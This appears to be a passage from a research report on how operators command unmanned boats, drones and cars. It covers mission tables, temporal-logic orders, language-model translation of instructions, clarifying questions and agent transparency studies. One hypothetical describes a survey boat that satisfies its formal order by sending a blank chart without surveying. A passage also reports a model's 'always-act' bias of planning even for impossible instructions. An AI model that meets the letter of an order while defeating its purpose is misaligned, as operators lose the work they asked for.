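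The method also becomes harder to use as missions grow. A mission with twenty goals in a row, each with three possible results, has only 60 entries in the table but about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Software can still check every entry, but a person can't read every sequence to see whether it makes sense. Some missions also need repetition, such as one of the four naval missions, in which a vehicle tracks a drifting lifeboat and must look for it repeatedly. Brutzman and colleagues list conditions that should end such a loop, including a deadline, low power and a maximum number of attempts, but leave adding them all to the mission language for future work.

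### Checking an order for contradictions and omissions

Before launch, software can also compare the order with an *ontology*, a formal description of what a mission may contain and how its parts relate. Under the school's rules, a mission starts with exactly one goal, and each result leads to at most one next goal. A vehicle qualifies only if it can achieve every goal and detect every constraint. The survey boat would not qualify if its description included no sensor that could measure the distance to moored craft.

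Finding an omission is harder than finding a contradiction. The ontology is written in a language developed for the web, which treats a statement nobody has made as unknown, not false. Reasoning software can detect a conflict in an order that both grants and denies permission to fire, but it finds none in an order that never mentions permission, because someone might have granted it elsewhere. Brutzman and colleagues therefore also run queries that search an order for missing prerequisites and compare it with the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire. One query might list every goal that involves lethal force but has no permission attached. Other rules, such as the ban on loops, need separate software because the language cannot express them fully.

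Someone still has to know which queries to write. In the hardest of the four missions, an enemy makes a hospital ship give off the radio and radar signals of a warship. Under one set of orders, the defenders respond to the signals at once with a swarm of robots and attack a protected ship, which is a war crime. The other set requires them to identify the ship more carefully and a person to confirm before any attack. Both sets could have complete tables and no contradictions, but the second works better because the people who wrote it thought of the deception.

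### The survey order as a formula

Temporal logic takes a different approach. The operator does not list steps but states conditions that the whole mission must meet, and any behaviour that meets them is acceptable. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way of reasoning about programs. Its main operators are these:

| Symbols | In words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G p, or □p | always p | p is true now and at every later moment |
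| F p, or ◇p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| X p, or ○p | next p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | p until q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that |

Temporal logic takes ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") from ordinary logic. Later versions add time limits, so F[0,10] p means that p becomes true within ten minutes.

Suppose the survey boat leaves at noon, which puts its deadline 120 minutes away. An engineer might write the order for the tanker like this:

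F[0,120] chart ∧ G ¬ferry ∧ G (shallow → F[0,1] report)

Here "chart" is true once the pilot has a chart that marks every unmeasured stretch, the end state given in the written order. "Ferry" is true while the boat is in the ferry lane, "shallow" when it measures a depth under 9 metres, and "report" when it sends that depth to the operator. In words, the pilot must have the chart by 14:00, and the boat must never enter the ferry lane and must report any shallow depth within a minute.

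The boat can satisfy this formula without leaving the dock. At 12:01 it sends the pilot a blank chart with the whole channel marked as unmeasured. The chart is on time and marks every gap, and the boat has stayed out of the ferry lane. It has nothing to report because it measured no depths. The operator allowed gaps in case something blocked a survey line, but the formula doesn't limit their size.

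One repair is to forbid the boat to send the chart until it has run every line:

F[0,120] chart ∧ (¬chart U line1) ∧ … ∧ (¬chart U line8) ∧ G ¬ferry ∧ G (shallow → F[0,1] report)

"Line1" becomes true when the boat has finished the first line, and the dots stand for the same condition on lines 2 to 7. The chart must arrive by 14:00 and cannot be sent until all eight lines are finished, so the boat must also finish the lines by 14:00.

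Engineers use such formulas to check plans or to build them. A *model checker* takes a plan and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and searches for any sequence of events that would violate the formula. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, which is often more useful than a bare warning. *Synthesis* software builds a plan from the formula, or reports that none exists. With the first formula, the checker would approve the blank chart, and synthesis software set to save fuel would choose it.

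Both can require a lot of computation. If the model divides the harbour into 1,000 positions and records which of the eight lines the boat has run, there are 256,000 combinations. With 20 lines there are about a billion. For the full logic, the worst-case computation needed for synthesis grows even faster as the formula gets longer, so engineers often use only simpler kinds of formula.

A plan must also rest on assumptions about the surroundings. If another craft may block a line all day, no plan can guarantee eight finished lines, and synthesis software will report this. The engineer can add the assumption that every line eventually becomes clear. The software can then produce a plan, but its guarantee no longer applies if a barge stays on a line. In that case, a formula of the form "if the lines become clear, then finish the survey" is true whatever the boat does, so the specification needs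 a further condition that covers blocked lines.

### Orders that cannot all be met

With the barge on the third line, the boat cannot satisfy the repaired formula. A formula is only true or false, so a chart with one small gap counts as a failure, just as no chart would. The operator needs a way to say which requirements the boat should give up first.

One method is to give each requirement a weight. Suppose an on-time chart is worth 50 points and each finished line 10, and the boat can send either five lines on time or eight lines late. The on-time chart scores 100 and the late one 80, so the boat sends five lines on time. If the operator had valued punctuality at 25 points, the scores would be 75 and 80, so the boat would send eight lines late and the tanker would arrive before the chart did. Few operators could say in advance whether punctuality is worth 25 points or 50.

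A strict ranking avoids these numbers, since no amount of a lower priority can outweigh a higher one. But when the outcome is uncertain, a boat whose first priority is to make an on-time chart as likely as possible will skip any line that adds even a slight risk of delay, and may send the blank chart again. A threshold works better. The operator could require a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time and have the boat run as many lines as it can within that limit.

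Some versions of temporal logic also measure by how much a vehicle meets or misses each condition. If a boat must stay at least 10 metres from moored craft, staying 12 metres away gives it a margin of 2 metres, and coming within 7 metres misses the limit by 3. A planner can then look for the least serious violation. But to compare metres with minutes, someone must again decide how many metres count as much as one minute.

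Miller built a weighted system to allocate a different scarce resource, the capacity of a battlefield radio network. A commander might rate the importance of requests for weather data at 0.2, but raise this to 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needs the data from a particular satellite. The software applies the most specific rule first. It also has to reconcile the priorities of several commanders. In one example, a junior commander rates a request at 0.9, but the next superior has chosen to overrule subordinates and rates it at 0.5. The commander above them both has chosen to average and rates it at 0.7, so the final value is 0.6. An operator of a shared survey boat would face the same problem if the harbour master and the tanker company ranked its tasks differently.

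### A grammar for command intent

None of these forms has a natural place for the reason behind an order. In 2006 and 2007 the linguist Ulrich Schade and the command-systems researcher Michael Hieb proposed a grammar for military orders that has one. Each order is a fixed sequence of slots for the action, who orders it, who carries it out, what it affects, where it happens, when it starts and ends, why it is ordered, and a label that other orders can use to refer to this one. The words in the slots come from a controlled vocabulary.

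The survey order might read: survey; harbour office; boat 1; seabed; channel between buoys A and B; start at 12:00; end no later than 14:00; in order to enable the tanker's passage; task 12. Software can parse this order without guessing which noun goes with which verb, and can reject an order that lacks a place or a recipient. Schade and Hieb extended the grammar to cover the commander's intent, with separate parts for the wider purpose, the key tasks and the end state.

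The grammar has a slot for the purpose and carries it to the vehicle intact, but the vehicle can use it only if other software supplies its meaning. To act on "enable the tanker's passage", the boat's software would need to account for the depth and clear channel that a tanker requires, and for the tanker pilot's need to have the information before arriving.

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which sets standards for exchanging data with military simulations, drew on this work for its Coalition Battle Management Language. In 2020 it approved a successor, C2SIM, which carries orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots. Standards closer to the vehicle mostly carry detailed commands and status reports, so an order that includes its purpose when it leaves headquarters can reach the autopilot as a list of positions. Among these standards, MAVLink is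 common on small civil craft, NATO's STANAG 4586 connects military drones to control stations, and JAUS serves mainly ground robots. The US Navy is using its Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture to standardise how the software components of its unmanned vessels connect, and Brutzman and colleagues recommend building their ethical constraints into it.

### What the forms still leave out

The boat's response to the barge depends on the form of its order:

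| Form | The operator settles | The vehicle's software settles | At the barge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint list | Places and their order | Motion between them | Keeps going unless a separate safety function stops it |
| Play | The type of mission and any chosen details | The rest of the plan | Replans within the play or reports that it cannot |
| Mission automaton | Goals and what follows each result | How to achieve each goal | Finishes the other lines, reports failure and starts the close passes |
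| Temporal logic | Conditions on the whole mission | Any behaviour that meets them | Finds another way to meet them or reports that none exists |
| Command grammar | Who, what, where, when and why | The method | Depends on the software that interprets the order |

The written order had no rule for warning the pilot about the barge, and none of these forms would by itself supply one. The vocabulary would need a term for a hazard to shipping, the boat would need a way to recognise one, and the order would need to require the boat to report it. The Naval Postgraduate School researchers deliberately limit their vocabulary to tasks that both people and vehicles understand well. This makes the orders easier to trust, but an operator with an unusual purpose may be unable to express it.

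Building the vocabulary also takes work, because engineers must write and test a behaviour for every goal and a detector for every constraint, and repeat much of this for each new vehicle. Plays spread the effort over many missions, but operators then have to keep track of the plays. Frost and colleagues reviewed feedback from 24 IMPACT users and found that the users wanted a clearer connection between the plays under way and the tasks they were meant to serve.

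Unforeseen conditions are the hardest to allow for. An exception in a mission automaton covers any problem the vehicle can detect, but it leads to the same next goal for all of them. Miller points out that a quarterback who cannot throw a Hail Mary pass may run with the ball instead, because every player knows that the point is to gain ground. For machines, he suggests at least applying built-in safeguards, such as the low-fuel warning, to a play before it begins.

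The researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School also require that the vehicle execute the same mission the operator approved, with no translation in between that could change its meaning. This is difficult for most operators. A harbour operator might manage it with a table of five goals, but probably not with a temporal logic formula, and would usually prefer to give the order in ordinary language and have software translate it.

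## Translating speech, text and gestures into vehicle actions

Suppose an operator facing a hovering delivery drone points at a row of sheds and says, "Drop it on that roof, on the right." The drone's software has to recognise the words and the gesture, work out which roof the operator means, choose an action, and fill in the numbers it requires. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a valid command that the operator never intended.

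Engineers were working on such interfaces well before today's language models. *A Multi-Modal Intelligent User Interface for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Platforms* (Taylor, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2012) describes a device that accepts speech, gestures and sketches, prompts the user for clarification, and then translates the result into the vehicle's command language.

### From the words to the movement

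Speech recognition can turn "climb to fifteen metres" into "climb to fifty metres", and both are sensible heights for a drone. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, point out that such errors can change an instruction without the speaker knowing. Gestures are even harder to interpret because people also move their arms for other reasons. A raised palm may mean "stop" or "hello", or the operator may be shading their eyes.

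The meaning of "that roof" depends on where the operator is pointing. If the software's estimate of the arm's direction is wrong by 5 degrees, the target point will be off by almost 9 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which could put the parcel on the wrong roof. "On the right" is ambiguous even if the software transcribes it correctly. The operator and the drone are facing each other, so the operator's right is the drone's left, and the phrase could also mean the right-hand side of a single roof.

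Lin and Kim (2026), in *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, tested this step with a simulated boat in a port. The operator describes a target, such as a green buoy, and the software finds objects in the camera image that might match. It discards likely distractions, such as reflections and piers, then picks the best candidate using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The boat reached its target in 90 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the task, and went to the wrong object in fewer than 3 per cent. In the hardest task, success fell from 90 to 40 per cent without the distraction filter, and to 50 per cent without the CLIP check.

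Lin and Kim also explain that better steering cannot correct a wrong choice of target, because the wrong buoy is still a valid destination and the boat travels to it smoothly and without a collision. The choice can also differ between phrases that people would consider equivalent. When Greer and colleagues used CLIP to find roadworks in driving videos, it scored 0.564 out of 1 with "road work ahead" but only 0.305 with "construction zone", though they also changed the description of a normal road paired with each phrase.

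The drone must next choose an action. "Drop it" could mean landing on the roof and releasing the parcel, letting it fall from a few metres up, or abandoning the delivery. The drone must also set parameters such as height and speed. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) argue that language models cannot judge how long a command should run or whether it will make a vehicle drift into an obstacle. In their planner for boats and underwater vehicles, a language model chooses the actions and a separate model of the vehicle's physics sets their duration.

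Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) propose a similar division of work in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, based on their experience at NATO's maritime research centre. They would leave control, perception and the execution of validated missions to conventional software. Language models would help operators diagnose faults, interpret data from the vehicle and adjust missions, tasks that take up much of the effort in sea trials.

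### Unknown words and invented readings

Many older interfaces accept only a fixed set of commands. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026), in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, cite DriveMLM, a 2023 driving system that works with short commands such as "change lane" and "slow down". It cannot represent an instruction to merge right after a silver van passes and then stop before the crosswalk. An interface that extracts only recognized words might keep the lane change but drop the condition to wait for the van. Rejecting the whole instruction would be safer, because the passenger would at least know that something was wrong.

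A language model can process the whole sentence, but it usually produces an interpretation even when the sentence is unclear or makes no sense. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *SCP-NL2TL* that existing software for translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for mission conditions, typically returns a formula for every input. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues describe an "always-act" bias in their driving tests, in which the model planned a path even when an instruction was unsafe or impossible.

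Designers can accept free-form input but restrict the output to a fixed set of commands. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which Anthropic's Claude had to find a picture on a wall and centre it in the drone's camera view. The drone accepts only simple commands such as "forward 50" and replies "ok" or "error". Software between Claude and the drone blocks any move that would end within 35 centimetres of an object the camera has seen, and a separate program checks whether the drone has found the picture.

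Each step took about nine seconds, most of it spent waiting for Claude to respond. That is acceptable for a drone hovering in a room, but a boat at six knots would travel almost 30 metres in that time. Gorpynich published videos but no success rate. The drone replies "ok" whenever it accepts a command, whether or not the command was a good one.

### Rewriting vague instructions for a drone

In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a drone's performance drops when people speak to it naturally. They used OpenFly-Agent, an AI model that flies a simulated drone by following written instructions and camera images. It was trained on detailed instructions, such as to turn right and go straight for 30 metres to a grey rectangular building with a flat roof. A person might just say, "Fly toward the building ahead."

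Chen and colleagues repeated the same 203 flights and changed only the instructions. A flight succeeded if it ended less than 20 metres from the goal. The drone succeeded in 31.03 per cent of flights with the detailed instructions, but in only 11.33 per cent with instructions written by 16 people. To get enough training examples, the researchers also had a language model shorten the detailed instructions into "weak" ones, and the drone succeeded in 15.27 per cent of flights with these.

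Their remedy, the Trajectory-Grounded Instruction Translator (TGIT), rewrites an instruction before the navigator receives it. They trained it on cases where the detailed instruction had worked and the weak one had failed, which suggested that the wording, not the navigator's flying, caused the failure. For each case, TGIT produced three rewrites from the weak instruction and camera images, and the navigator flew all three in simulation. Training then favoured the wordings that led to better flights and left the navigator unchanged.

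| Instructions the navigator received | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| Detailed originals | 31.03% |
| Weak | 15.27% |
| Weak, rewritten by a language model with examples in its prompt | 19.70% |
| Weak, rewritten by a model trained to imitate target wordings | 29.55% |
| Weak, rewritten by TGIT | 37.93% |
| Written by people | 11.33% |
| Written by people, rewritten by TGIT | 32.51% |

TGIT beat even the detailed original instructions, so this navigator works best with wording that differs from most of what it saw in training. However, the 37.93 per cent result comes from the simulated scene that also supplied TGIT's training cases. In scenes that were new to the navigator, TGIT raised success on weak instructions from 4.95 to 20.79 per cent. Rewriting also cannot make up for a navigator's poor flying. Another navigator, AirVLN-Agent, failed every flight in unfamiliar scenes regardless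 of the wording.

The rewrites must add details that the weak instruction lacks. "Fly toward the building ahead" gives no distance and doesn't describe the roof, so TGIT must infer both from the camera images and from patterns in its training. Each instruction in the benchmark has one correct destination, and a translator can learn which kind of destination is usual. If an operator wants a different building, the more detailed instruction makes the drone more likely to fly to the wrong one.

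### How a passenger's wording changes the path

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues studied how the wording of instructions affects the path an AI system plans for a car. They used OpenEMMA, which plans a car's next few seconds of movement from its front camera. They tested it on 849 recorded scenes of real driving. Annotators had watched each scene and written what a taxi passenger might have said to make the driver move that way. The researchers measured the average distance between the planned path and the one the driver took.

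Without an instruction, the average error was more than 6,000 metres, because the system occasionally planned paths far outside the scene. Instructions prevented most of these failures. After the researchers excluded about twenty extreme scenes, the error was 2.88 metres without an instruction and 2.93 metres with an average instruction. The best wording for each scene gave 2.73 metres and the worst 3.11.

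Picking the best wording afterwards exaggerates the benefit, because the model's output varies somewhat from run to run and the best of several runs would look better than a single run even if wording had no effect. Patterns across many instructions are more informative. Instructions of up to four words increased the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while those of nine to twelve words reduced it slightly, from 2.92 to 2.89 metres. Instructions that mentioned no object, such as "Go straight", made the paths worse on average, while those that mentioned a moving object, such as "Follow the yellow car", made them a little better.

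People tend to use short commands when they are in a hurry. Greer and colleagues add that passengers say things like "right here" and "over there", which a human driver would understand but a model may not. They recommend that software identify the action the passenger wants and connect it to objects in view, so that a small change in wording does not change the vehicle's path.

### Jev and the unsafe requests

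A driving system also needs to be able to decline a request. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes such a system, built around Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released to a limited group of users in September 2026. Jev takes about 0.13 seconds to assign probabilities to a set of predefined answers, and it does not generate text.

When a passenger speaks, the software queries Jev on four points: whether the passenger is explicitly asking the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law; whether the command is unrelated to driving; how aggressively the car should drive; and which manoeuvre, if any, the passenger wants. If the probability that the command is unsafe is at least 80 per cent, the car refuses it. If the probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, the car holds the command for clarification. Below 20 per cent, the car carries out the command unless it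 is unrelated to driving.

Qu and colleagues tested this on 138 commands in English and Chinese. The system blocked all 23 unsafe commands, such as requests to tailgate or run a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. The result is good, but the sample is small. A system that missed 12 per cent of unsafe requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all 23. The other ten commands were borderline, and the system held three of them and refused none. In the driving simulations, the system simply did not carry out a held command, so the tests did not show whether a clarifying question would have helped.

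A second model predicts the two seconds following each possible driving action, and Jev uses these predictions to choose an action. In a simulated motorway merge, the predictions cut the share of cars that collided from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. The system achieved the passenger's intent in 93 per cent of trials with 24 commands.

"Intent" is defined narrowly here, by measurable results. A request to go faster counts as achieved if the car's average speed rises by at least 2 metres a second, and a request to stop counts if the car ends up almost stationary. In the main study, one passenger asks the car to pull over and stop. The simulated road has no shoulder, so a car that stops in its lane has completed the task, though on a real motorway it would be in serious danger. When passengers asked the car to let another vehicle merge, that vehicle got ahead in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with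 75 per cent when there was no request.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is useful when several readings remain likely and they lead to different actions. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that checks both conditions. If smoke lies ahead, for example, the planner works out one route assuming the smoke is safe and another assuming it is dangerous. If the routes differ enough, a language model writes a yes-or-no question for the operator; otherwise the planner doesn't ask. The planner also asks when the instruction could refer to several objects, such as two boxes.

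In a simulated search of a burning warehouse, the planner succeeded in every run and asked an average of 1.4 questions. A version that asked about every uncertainty also succeeded in every run but averaged 2.0 questions, and a version that never asked succeeded in 77 per cent of runs. Fang and colleagues then ran 20 trials in which a real drone had to fetch medicine from one of several boxes. The drone succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the planner could ask questions and 35 per cent when it could not. A planner that cannot ask has to guess among similar boxes, so this comparison mainly shows that getting an answer helps. The simulation is better evidence that the planner chose its questions well.

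The costs of the possible mistakes matter too. Suppose the operator of the survey boat types, "Survey the channel as far as the red buoy," and the chart shows two red buoys, an inner one and an outer one a kilometre further on. If the boat stops at the inner buoy when the operator meant the outer one, the tanker's pilot will be missing half the depths. If it continues to the outer buoy when the operator meant the inner one, it only wastes time and fuel. The operator might rate the losses like this:

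| What the boat does | Operator meant the outer buoy | Operator meant the inner buoy |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys to the outer buoy | 0 | 20 |
| Surveys to the inner buoy | 100 | 0 |
| Asks before it leaves | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the software estimates a 60 per cent probability that the operator meant the outer buoy. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × 20 = 8 for surveying to the outer buoy and 0.6 × 100 = 60 for stopping at the inner one. Asking has a penalty of 5, so the boat should ask. If the probability is 80 per cent, the expected penalty for surveying to the outer buoy falls to 4, and the boat should leave without asking.

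A boat that cannot ask the operator a question should sometimes act on the less likely reading of a command. If the probability that the operator meant the outer buoy is only 20 per cent, going there has an expected loss of 16 and stopping at the inner one has an expected loss of 20, so the boat should go to the outer buoy. If the boat can ask, then with these losses it should do so whenever the probability of the outer buoy is between 5 and 75 per cent. The software therefore needs to be 75 per cent sure of the outer buoy to go there without asking, but 95 per cent sure of the inner one to stop there.

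Asking is also less useful if the operator may answer wrongly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator misreads the question and names the wrong buoy. In the 60 per cent case, the expected loss from asking is then 5 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = 11.8, so the boat would do better to go straight to the outer buoy, for an expected loss of 8. If the two red buoys were only a few metres apart, both readings would produce the same survey lines, and the boat would have no reason to ask, whatever the probabilities.

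### A translator that asks for help

This calculation depends on the software's probabilities, which are hard to get right. A common way to estimate them is to have a language model translate the instruction several times and count how often the translations agree. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they gave twenty examples of instructions with correct formulas. It got 48 per cent of its translations wrong. The result was usually wrong when five translations disagreed, but it was still wrong 37.5 per cent of the time when all five agreed.

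Wang and colleagues therefore combine agreement with a second check, in which one language model translates the formula back into English and another compares it with the original instruction. Their software accepts a formula only if its combined score passes a threshold, which they set so that the software accepts a wrong formula for at most 10 per cent of all instructions. For one type of temporal logic, it accepted 34.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's translations. Because the limit applies to all instructions, not just the accepted ones, up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For another type, the translations were so unreliable that the software rejected all of them.

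*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by asking a person to choose between readings. The software builds each formula one piece at a time. At each step, it prompts GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and keeps every answer that appears often enough. The researchers set this threshold using 200 earlier tasks with known solutions, so that the correct formula should be kept at a rate the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. If only one answer remains, the software uses it. If several remain, it sends the same prompt to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the answers that both models support. It asks the user to choose only if more than one answer still remains.

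The researchers tested the method first on delivery robot instructions similar to those used to set the threshold, and then on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages and exploring.

| Target success rate | Correct, familiar tasks | Familiar tasks with a question | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
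| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

A version that always used GPT-4o's most frequent answer and never asked for help got 87.4 per cent of familiar tasks right. The full method reached 94.44 per cent without asking the user anything, so the second model probably accounts for much of the improvement. Without the second model, the software had to question the user in 30 to 36.5 per cent of tasks.

On unfamiliar tasks, the method missed its targets by a wide margin and asked few extra questions. At the 99 per cent target, it failed on 15.5 per cent of tasks but asked for help on only 6 per cent. Most of these failures occurred because none of the models' answers was correct. Asking the user cannot fix such failures, because the user can only pick one of those answers or stop the translation.

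Many of the mistakes on familiar tasks were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument instead of F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument). The wrong version requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. If the robot started somewhere else, a planner would detect the error because no plan could satisfy the formula. Other bracket errors can produce a wrong mission that the robot can still carry out.

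Some instructions have no single correct translation. One told the robot to avoid region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may make the delivery at any time, or that it must reach street 4 first. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the freer reading as correct and counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that their method may do worse for a user who interprets such instructions differently. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains 114 instructions with conflicting correct answers, so even a much better language model could not match them all.

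### Reaching the place without knowing the purpose

Most of these experiments measure where a vehicle goes or whether a formula matches a reference, and neither measure shows that the software has captured why the operator gave the instruction. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that a path close to the driver's does not prove that their model understood the passenger. One command that Qu and colleagues used does include a reason: "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly." But their tests measured only speed and safety over a few seconds, so a car that drove quickly and safely past the right exit would still have scored well.

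The survey boat's original order was worded the same for the tanker and the lost anchor, so software could identify both buoys perfectly and still fail to determine how to respond to the barge.

A better test would give the software the same destination with different reasons and then change the conditions, much as Shattuck did with the company commanders. For example, a drone might be told to take medicine to a clinic's front door because a nurse is waiting there. If the nurse has moved to the back door, a drone that still lands at the front will reach its assigned destination without getting the medicine to the person who needs it.

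It is also unclear whether ordinary language conveys intent better than older methods do. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, but leaves a comparison with manual waypoint planning to future work. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional experience of drones or robots watched clips of different interfaces completing the same tasks. They chose the paper's language-based interface significantly more often than PromptCraft, another such interface, although delays on long sequences of actions made it less popular. Because the viewers did not give the orders themselves, they could judge whether a flight went smoothly but not whether the drone did what they would have meant by them.

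Operators know what they meant, so if the vehicle shows them its interpretation of an order, they can correct any mistake before launch.

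## Confirming what the vehicle understood and what it will do

Most vehicles already reply to a command, but the reply, like the hobby drone's "ok", usually shows only that the software received a message it could process. A survey boat will acknowledge an order even if it has the wrong buoy in its plan. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, warns that a software agent's model of the world may not match the operator's, which may lead the agent to misinterpret the intent of a command.

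A *read-back* is more informative. It is the vehicle's statement, before it acts, of what it understood and plans to do.

### Four kinds of read-back

Suppose the operator tells the survey boat to survey the channel as far as the red buoy by 14:00. The operator is looking for a lost anchor but doesn't mention it.

| Read-back | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the order | The speech software recorded the deadline as 14:40 | There are two red buoys, and the software chose the wrong one |
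| The planned route on a chart | The lines stop at the wrong buoy | The boat is measuring depths for a tanker, a job that starts with the same eight lines |
| The inferred goal | The operator wants the anchor, not the depths | If a barge blocks the third line, where the anchor probably lies, the boat will skip that line |
| What the boat will do if conditions change | The boat would skip the third line | If the sonar detects the anchor early, the boat will finish all eight lines before reporting it |

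The last error goes unnoticed because nobody thought of that case. Listing more cases helps only up to a point. The boat's five-goal mission table allowed 51 sequences of results, and few operators would read 51 conditional statements before a morning's survey. The statements worth showing are those about events that are likely, such as a blocked line, or dangerous, such as a fault in the ferry lane.

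A chart also leaves out whatever the software doesn't draw. If it shows only the route, a Global Hawk's taxi path looks the same at 15 knots as at 155. The read-back has to come from the plan the vehicle will execute. If a language model writes "the boat will stay out of the ferry lane" from the operator's words, while a separate planner routes the boat across it, the operator approves a false statement.

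Operators can also test how the boat would respond to changed conditions by placing an imaginary barge on the chart and checking the new route before the boat leaves the dock. Shattuck similarly tested how company commanders responded to changed conditions.

### Plans, reasons and predictions

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model*, a scheme for what an agent should show its operator. Its three levels are based on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next.

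At level 1, the agent shows its present state, goal and plan. For the survey boat, this might be its position on the third line and the five lines still to come. Level 2 adds its reasons, including constraints such as the 10-metre distance from moored craft. Level 3 adds predictions and their uncertainty. The boat might forecast that it will finish at 13:54, with a 90 per cent chance of finishing by 14:00, and show that the tide is the main unknown.

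*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains why the reasons matter. An operator who knows that one of the agent's constraints is unimportant today can tell the agent to ignore it, but only if the display shows that the constraint shaped the plan. If the ferries are on strike, for example, the survey boat's operator can let it use the ferry lane. When time is short, a display may need only two of the three levels, the plan and its predicted outcome, according to a review by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency.

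A level 3 prediction does not fully replace the last read-back in the table, because an operator told that the boat has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time still does not know what it will do in the other 10 per cent of cases.

### Choosing between Plan A and Plan B

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. College students directed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information that the students received as messages, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

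Each student completed eight missions seeing only the plans, eight seeing the plans and the agent's reasons, and eight also seeing uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The first two rows below use figures from the DST Group review, and the third is their average, weighted by the five correct and three wrong recommendations.

| Result | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
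|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Showing reasons accounted for nearly all the improvement in accepting good plans, and showing uncertainty as well led students to reject more of the bad ones. Neither response time nor workload increased. The conditions were favourable, though, because the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and each student saw only three wrong recommendations with each display.

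Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, and Barnes and colleagues report that the gain was clearest in rejecting wrong plans. But this time people took longer to decide as the display showed more information. The DST Group review notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report enough statistics to show whether all the differences were reliable.

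Other experiments found that extra detail can be useless or harmful. People working with a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies understood it better when it displayed its predictions, but also displaying its uncertainty did not help further. In a study by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the message included a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this benefit disappeared when the message also included the age of the report. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, since the fog may have lifted or spread.

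*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, eight of which used Chen's model. It found that transparency had a promising overall effect, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and with how well designers integrated the information into the main display.

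### Better at accepting than at rejecting

More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia cast doubt on the improvement in rejecting wrong plans, the most valuable part of the 2016 result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out something on the map, such as rain on a vehicle's path, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display showed which factors the program had included and how much each counted, so a careful reader could find the mistake.

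Students accepted correct recommendations about 91 per cent of the time with the fuller display, compared with about 86 per cent without it, and decided roughly a second faster. They rejected incorrect ones 73 per cent of the time with the fuller display and 72 per cent without it.

About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". The labels reflected real differences in accuracy, since 60 per cent of the "somewhat confident" recommendations were right, compared with 90 per cent of the "highly confident" ones. They produced no overall benefit. Students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of those marked "highly confident", so the "highly confident" label made the rarer errors harder to catch.

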